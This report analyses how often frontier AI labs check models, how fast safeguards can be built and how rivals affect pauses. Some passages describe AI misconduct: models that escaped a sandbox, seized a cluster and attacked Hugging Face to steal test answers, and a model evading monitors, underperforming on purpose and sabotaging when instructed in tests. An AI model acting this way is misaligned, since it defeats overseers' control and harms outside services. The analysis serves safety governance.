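OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no fixed interval between checks. OpenAI runs automated tests before any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. These deployments include significant AI agents that only its own staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. OpenAI will also test a model during development if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. An internal safety group can then order a deeper investigation.

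With this arrangement, checks become more frequent as deployments do. OpenAI chose automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. But a test before one deployment can't show that the lagging indicator for the Critical level has been met, because that indicator requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Someone has to track the pace separately, and the framework doesn't specify how often to review it.

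Google must assess a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It reassesses later versions if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine its earlier conclusion about their risks. Google's framework also covers internal use. It counts automating AI research as an example of high-risk internal deployment, and a model that has reached one of the research levels needs approval before Google uses it this way.

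Google needs the approval only once it knows that the model has reached the level, but the assessment that would normally show this is due before external release. By then, the model could have been doing research inside Google for months. Google says that it manages risk throughout development, "as appropriate", and it can draw on its own record of speeding up research, but neither commits it to a date.

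| Company | When it must check | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold growth in effective compute, and every three months | Covered during training |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Fourfold growth, or six months of other improvements | Covered |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | A report every three to six months, with updates in between | Covered if Anthropic judges that they add significant risk |
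| OpenAI | Before deployments that could reach a threshold | Significant agents covered |
| Google | Before first external release, and after material changes | High-risk uses need approval once a model has reached a level |

### How much progress fits between two checks?

If the pace is constant, the calculation is simple:

progress between checks = length of the gap × pace

The table gives the result in terms of the old pace:

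| Gap | At twice the old pace | At five times | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 113 days | 226 days | 565 days | 1,130 days |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 7 months | 14 months | almost 3 years | almost 6 years |

In 2023, Anthropic's interval between checks covered three months of progress at the pace of the time. A six-month interval at double that pace would cover what took twelve months at the 2023 pace, four times as much. At ten times the 2023 pace, a company could make more progress between one check and the next than separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5.

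The pace could also change during the gap. In the earlier example, in which AI takes over another five percentage points of the research each month, overall progress goes from 1.5 to 5 times its old pace in under five months. A company that checks every six months could find nothing alarming at one check and be past OpenAI's fivefold pace at the next. The rise from double to fivefold takes two months, so all of it could happen even between checks three months apart.

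The 113-day delay in the table actually occurred, between 15 July, the cut-off of Anthropic's August report, and 5 November, when METR published its review. At double the old pace, anyone who relied on METR's judgement of those models was behind by as much progress as the old pace would produce in 226 days, or about seven and a half months.

Anthropic took 30 of the 113 days to publish its report, and the other 83 passed before METR's review appeared. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers for public comments within 30 days of receiving a report. A review published 30 days after the report would have cut the total to 60 days, or 120 days of progress at the old pace, but METR would have had less time to examine the evidence. The delay didn't by itself hold up the trigger, because Anthropic can decide it has met the threshold without waiting for a reviewer.

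### Checks tied to progress

Anthropic's old fourfold rule had the advantage that checks would come sooner if progress sped up. By Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024, effective compute grew about 12-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8), leaving out improvements made after the first stage of training. At that rate, fourfold growth takes

log 4 / log 12 ≈ 0.56 years

or a little under seven months. The table shows how this interval shrinks at higher speeds, along with the time it takes to use up the remaining factor of 1.5 in the original buffer:

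| Pace | Time between checks | Time to use up the remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 205 days | 60 days |
| Twice | 103 days | 30 days |
| Five times | 41 days | 12 days |
| Ten times | 21 days | 6 days |

In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish a full round of tests within about a month. At double the old pace, the margin would have lasted just long enough to finish the tests. At five times the old pace, a model could have reached the dangerous level more than two weeks before the evaluators finished, and at ten times, the next round would have been due before the previous one was over. These figures are averages, but real growth comes in jumps as companies finish training runs.

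Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need a check at every doubling. With a sixfold buffer, that would leave room for a threefold increase during testing, which would take about 33 days at five times the old pace. But checks would then be due every three weeks, so several teams would have to test different versions at the same time.

The rule also fails if the company can't measure progress well enough to know when a check is due. In 2023 Anthropic gave test-set loss as an example of how to track effective compute. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a schedule based on loss alone would have triggered few checks, if any, over that period. By 2025 Anthropic planned to use tasks in areas such as coding and science instead, but called the measurement an open research question.

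### Larger buffers

A company that can't test more often can set its alarm to go off at a lower level of capability. For a 2023 test of whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, and it would raise the alarm if the model passed half the tasks. A model could therefore trigger the alarm while still failing most of its attempts.

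However, a buffer measured in capability gets shorter in time as progress speeds up. A sixfold buffer is worth almost nine months at the old pace, but only about four and a half months at double the pace and under two at five times. To keep nine months of warning at double the old pace, the company would need a buffer of

6² = 36

and at five times the pace, 6⁵, or almost 8,000. No test could plausibly predict a dangerous ability that far ahead. A large buffer would also produce many more false alarms, and a company might respond by moving the alarm. Google's framework allows this in some cases, which could use up the buffer if Google misjudged how far the model was from the real level.

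Buffers work best when abilities improve smoothly. If abilities jump suddenly, a single new model could pass both the alarm level and the dangerous level before anyone tests it.

### Monitoring all the time

Continuous monitoring could make the gap between measurements very short. The American think tank IFP lists figures that AI companies could track and publish, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A company could collect most of these daily. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. The company could also use these logs to measure how quickly AI was taking over research, although it doesn't list this as one of their purposes.

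Even with daily data, the trend would be noisy. With METR's time horizons, a single model's results might not show a doubled growth rate for about four months, however often someone checked them. Someone must also decide what the data mean. Anthropic's private estimate in August was already close to a doubling, so a rule for acting on uncertain estimates might have helped more than a newer estimate.

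Monitoring becomes less trustworthy if AI does most of it. Anthropic warns that, once research is automated, AI may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A company would then need people or independent systems to check the monitoring, which would bring back some of the delay.

### What the law adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's frontier AI act, Senate Bill 53, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its safety report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Under both sets of rules, it reassesses the framework at least once a year. If AI progress became five times faster, one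 year would bring as much progress as five years did before.

OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. At the pace OpenAI uses to define Critical, a new generation might take only four weeks, so this exception could apply most of the time. Each released model would come with a new report, but if a release were delayed, the old report could stay in force longer than intended.

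The framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A model that did what its developers asked and made their research five times as fast might not be covered. According to IFP, California's act and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks that do apply to internal models, but neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. IFP also says neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a July 2026 incident in which unreleased models broke out of a restricted environment, took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services. California does protect employees who report, at any time, what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger.

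The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to state whether internal use was involved. They would also have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the bill's sponsor had revised it and that it was not yet law. Even if research sped up tenfold, developers would make only about a month's progress, at the old pace, in 72 hours. But the 72-hour deadline applies only after an incident, so a speed-up without one would not trigger it.

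The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closer to being a legal trigger on automated research. It would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. That wording might exclude the most likely case, in which researchers ask a model for help and it makes them much faster.

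## Can the safeguards be ready in time?

A trigger that fires early helps little if the safeguards it calls for take longer to build than the warning time allows. The time needed depends partly on what the company has promised to build. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI decided to rewrite their promises as their models approached the thresholds.

### What Anthropic asks of itself

Until February 2026, if a model had crossed AI R&D-4, the old threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. It would also have had to protect the model under its ASL-3 security standard. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a numbered package of safeguards.) For AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration, Anthropic's *Responsible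 Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required at least ASL-4 security. But Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about the models.

It abandoned that plan before any model reached those levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has two separate lists for automated research. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do:

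- keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems
- run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- get better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with a review by at least one outside party

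The other list is for the whole industry and is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states and the company's own staff and chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The developer also has to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, with evidence that holds up even if AI systems have tampered with some of it. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this list unilaterally.

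The company list consists mostly of activities, unlike the industry list of results. Anthropic could finish its own list and still be unable to argue that its models were safe. It also accepts that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force when the trigger fired in November, still has separate sections for the industry recommendations and the company's roadmap.

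Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic must do at least as well. If one rival is close behind and nobody can tell how careful it is, neither commitment applies, and Anthropic may continue or pause as it chooses. That seems closer to the situation in late 2026 than either of the two it planned for.

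*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the policy's rewrite, concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was committing to pause even if other companies didn't, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, argues that honesty about a company's constraints is better than commitments it won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

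GovAI has a point, because the rewrite changed what happens if the hardest safeguards aren't ready but didn't make them any slower to build. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, so late safeguards would have forced it to delay those models.

### The requirements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When a model reaches High for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. When a model reaches High for cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against misaligned behaviour during large-scale use inside the company. The difference is odd, because a model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the company. OpenAI may ask for a separate report on misalignment if the model can also work alone for long periods.

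At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. That condition only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, but it would have to build them too, because it separately requires that they sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The April 2025 framework contains no Critical standard, so a halt would have to last at least until OpenAI devised one.

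Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires a safety case once a model reaches one of its research levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind needs one before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk use internally, but not before it develops the model further. It could therefore train the next model while still writing the safety case for the last one.

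Google DeepMind also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, but it can accept less if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because it matches the protection of other models with similar ability. If no company had strong security, this exception would mean that none had to be the first to adopt it. Google DeepMind may also wait until a model reaches a capability level before deciding which measures to apply, and some of the preparation would then start only when the trigger fired. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a stricter security standard called Level 2+ but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

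### How long have safeguards taken so far?

The best record of how long safeguards take to prepare is for ASL-3. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in some detail in its first policy in September 2023 and activated the safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. That probably overstates how long the work takes, because for much of the time no model needed the protection.

A later starting point is October 2024, when Anthropic published its plans. The plans had four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who gets access, filters that scan requests and answers as they appear, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). They also included a long list of security controls, many of them already in place. Anthropic activated the safeguards seven months later. If progress ran at double the old pace, those seven months would bring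 as much progress as 14 months did before.

In the month of activation, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that the dangers at that level didn't justify defending against these insiders. For AI R&D-4, the main worry was sabotage by the model itself, so theft mattered less.

Stronger security has no such record. The research institute RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale that goes up to SL5. Anthropic's industry list would probably require about SL4. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Davidson's protective measures include security that a well-resourced state can't defeat, which may mean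 SL5. A company that began working on such security only when its trigger fired would almost certainly be too late.

For the measures it does plan to take, Anthropic publishes a roadmap with target dates. This is how they stood on 19 October 2026, three weeks before Anthropic declared its threshold met:

| Goal | Target date | Status, or time left when the trigger fired |
|---|---|---|
| Outperform paid outsiders at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
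| Prototypes of extreme security | 30 September 2026 | Broadly finished |
| Alignment checks against Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Central records of AI development, searched by AI | 1 January 2027 | 52 days |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | 52 days |
| Proposals on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | 66 days |
| A strong majority of the planned security improvements | 1 July 2027 | 233 days |

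Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which it thought plausible "as soon as early 2027". The trigger fired before then, when the largest security project was still almost eight months from its target date.

Whether eight months is too long depends on how automation proceeds. If AI takes over another five percentage points of the research each month, as in the earlier example, progress goes from double to five times its old pace in two months. The records would arrive about a week before that point and the security improvements almost six months after it. If the share of work left to people instead halves every four months, the same rise takes almost 13 months, and the security improvements would arrive five months early. Both cases assume that the danger point is five times the old pace. By Davidson's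 lower standard, the company was already near the danger point when the trigger fired.

The dates are also uncertain. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions, includes a goal that slipped. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of its work on isolated networks by 15 May, but it moved the date to 30 September so the same people could work on more urgent security improvements. By then it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". In October it reported prototypes that showed how much isolation would slow its staff down, but it had not concentrated on the physical security that isolated networks would also need.

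The alignment goal is harder to judge. Anthropic kept its principles public and included alignment assessments in its safety reports. It stopped one routine check of its training data after finding that the check caught nothing new, which seems reasonable. But it tested its own arguments about alignment less than it had intended. Under the July version of this goal, Anthropic could also start using a new model internally before finishing its alignment audit, so in a fast loop the model might help build its successor before the audit was done.

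### OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026

No company has yet had to respond to a Critical level for AI self-improvement, but OpenAI has responded to one for cybersecurity, where its framework prescribes the same halt. That case began with the July break-out, when two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
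|---|---|
| 25 July | Outside experts suggest that the models may have been Critical |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical for another model, Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes a two-week training pause; its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
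| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The experts spoke to Nolan (2026) for the *Fortune* article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models would count as Critical on a plain reading of the policy. But Johnson saw room for dispute because a Critical model has to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the standard. It later designated Astra as the first Critical model, so it evidently never gave that rating to the models behind the attack.

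OpenAI responded quickly to Astra. After a few days of tests, it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical, and the next day, 7 August, it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. It would take much longer to recognise that a threshold for the pace of research had been crossed.

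The pause was substantial but partial. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs were continuing, but many other workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI put safety research first in the queue and reported great cost and delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

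Counting from 7 August, OpenAI needed three weeks to restart the large run and less than four to release the model. This is far faster than the seven months for ASL-3, but the early threshold had already led OpenAI to work on its safeguards. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, and had strengthened its safeguards in that area with each release since.

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it declared Astra Critical. By the time of the declaration, it already considered the safeguards sufficient, so there was no work left for the formal halt to stop. Pausing while the evidence was still uncertain probably did more good than waiting for certainty and then halting everything would have. But the early pause left OpenAI to decide which work to pause and when the safeguards were good enough.

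There was still no general standard for OpenAI to meet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its safety framework now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this documentation almost four weeks after releasing its first Critical model.

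### Would the same safeguards work for automated research?

Some of OpenAI's measures wouldn't help with the danger from automated AI research. Much of the danger from a model that can hack comes from outside users, and OpenAI can train the model to refuse their harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests in one set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Such training wouldn't prevent automated AI research, because the user is OpenAI itself and it wants the model to comply.

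Other measures would all be useful for a model that helps to build its successors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of everything it does and an alignment test it must pass before internal use. If OpenAI's Critical trigger for self-improvement fired now, part of the preparation would already be complete.

The monitoring is also fairly cheap. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power of the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a company could then run

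1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83

times as many AI researchers. Under the square-root rule, software progress would be about 0.91 times as fast. A company in a race might accept a loss of 9%, whereas it would probably resist a halt of several months.

But monitoring can become less effective as models become more capable. OpenAI's system reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra has more control over that text than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When instructed in tests to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and outside such tests Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

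Safeguards may not stay ready after a given date, because monitoring that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, and a faster loop brings the next model sooner. If a safeguard takes six months to build and stays adequate for a year at the old pace of progress, the company has six months to spare in building its replacement. At double that pace, the safeguard stays adequate for only six months, so the company has no time to spare. Any faster pace leaves gaps between one safeguard and its replacement.

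### Can AI speed up the safeguards too?

The best reply to all this is that the models which speed up AI research will speed up safety research as well. Anthropic, for example, built an automated system to find jailbreaks for the filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders it had paid to do the same between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks to months. Anthropic met this goal 87 days early, although it had been only moderately confident of meeting it at all.

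Safety work could gain more from AI than capabilities research does. A ninefold researcher uplift makes software progress only three times as fast under the square-root rule. Writing monitoring software or fixing security holes needs few large experiments, so the same uplift might make that work nine times as fast. A nine-month safety project would then take one month. Software would advance by three months' worth at the old pace during that month, compared with nine months' worth if the project were done without AI.

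That advantage disappears if part of the project has to wait for something else. Suppose three of the nine months go into construction, which AI can't speed up. The project then takes

6/9 + 3 ≈ 3.7 months

and at three times the old pace, software advances by 11 months' worth in that time. The company would finish the project much sooner than before but with more capable models to protect against.

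So it matters what each safeguard has to wait for:

| Safeguard | What limits its speed | How much AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding jailbreaks | Computing power | A great deal, as Anthropic found |
| Searching development records | Software and computing power | A great deal, if people can trust the AI that does it |
| Isolating research systems | Moving each workload and testing it | Partly |
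| Assessing alignment | Judgement about what the evidence means | Partly |
| Physical security at data centres | Construction and equipment | Little |
| Vetting staff in sensitive roles | Background checks and hiring | Little |
| Security against leading states | Help from government agencies | Little |
| Outside review | The reviewers' time and access | Partly |
| Limits on the whole industry | Agreement between companies or governments | Little |

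AI speeds up work on safeguards most when feedback is quick and clear. For example, a system can try thousands of jailbreaks against a filter because each one clearly succeeds or fails. There is no comparable way to score an argument that a model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic also warned that examining a new model's internal workings might take longer than getting the model ready for release.

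Some evidence takes too long to gather, even with AI's help. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The same could happen to a careful trial of how much AI helps researchers.

Physical security has also become more urgent. Anthropic added it to the roadmap in October because it was building more of its own data centres. A company can begin this work years ahead, since guards and locked rooms are useful even if a feedback loop never starts. The slow safeguards on the list should depend least on a trigger.

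### Rivals that keep going

A company that pauses in time stops the loop only on its own chips. Suppose the company and a rival are both progressing at twice the old pace, and the company's lead equals three months of progress at the old pace. If the company pauses completely, the rival catches up in six weeks. That is less time than Anthropic had left for even the safeguards due soonest in its roadmap.

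Anthropic argues in version 3.0 of its policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on leading models. This is its main reason for splitting the policy in two. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its own safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted them.

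The argument is sound but incomplete. Every leading company can make it, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. It is also weaker for dangers from the company's own model, because a pause would prevent that model from corrupting its successors even if a rival went on to build a dangerous one. Pausing could also slow rivals a little, since they may benefit from the leader's published research and from hiring its former staff.

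Anthropic once hoped that reaching a threshold would itself persuade others to act, but concluded in February 2026 that this had mostly failed. Its tests had ended in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer show that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic took precautions itself, but its uncertainty weakened its case to governments and competitors. The determination in November had a similar weakness, because outsiders couldn't see much of the evidence behind it.

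### Pacing the frontier together

The joint statement that laboratory leaders signed in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", made this a shared concern. If several companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, each has some reason to think the others would welcome more time. But Anthropic's commitment to match rivals' safeguards applies only if it has strong evidence about those safeguards, and a joint statement doesn't provide that.

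OpenAI moved in the same direction in the autumn. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the laboratories and for government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. It also promised concrete proposals on pacing soon. In a later post, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a series of shared thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass. Anthropic has promised to publish proposals on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 or explain why it decided not to.

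Agreements of this kind take time, and a company can't use AI to speed them up. They also need some way to check that rivals comply, which is difficult because a company's pace of research is hard to measure even from inside.

IFP, the Institute for Progress, has proposed that companies shift resources at a threshold. Such a shift could act as a partial brake while also providing labour for the safeguards. Suppose a company whose software advances at three times its old pace moves half of its researchers, human and AI, and half of its computing power for experiments from capabilities to safety. In the simple growth model, software progress falls to 1.5 times its old pace. If hardware keeps growing as before, overall progress falls from double the old pace to

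(1.5 + 1) / 2 = 1.25

times that pace. If two thirds of the resources moved, close to the split Davidson wants for AI researchers, overall progress would return to its old pace.

A company might find this easier to accept than a halt, because its staff would stay busy and its models would keep improving. It might also be easier to evade. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can be described as either safety research or product development, so the company or its auditors would have to decide in advance what counts as safety research.

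The shift also preserves more of a company's lead than stopping would. A rival that stayed at double the old pace would need four months to make up a three-month lead if the leader moved half its resources, compared with six weeks if the leader stopped. The safety teams would have those four months and half of the company's AI researchers. Anthropic would still have needed its main security improvements almost four months ahead of schedule.
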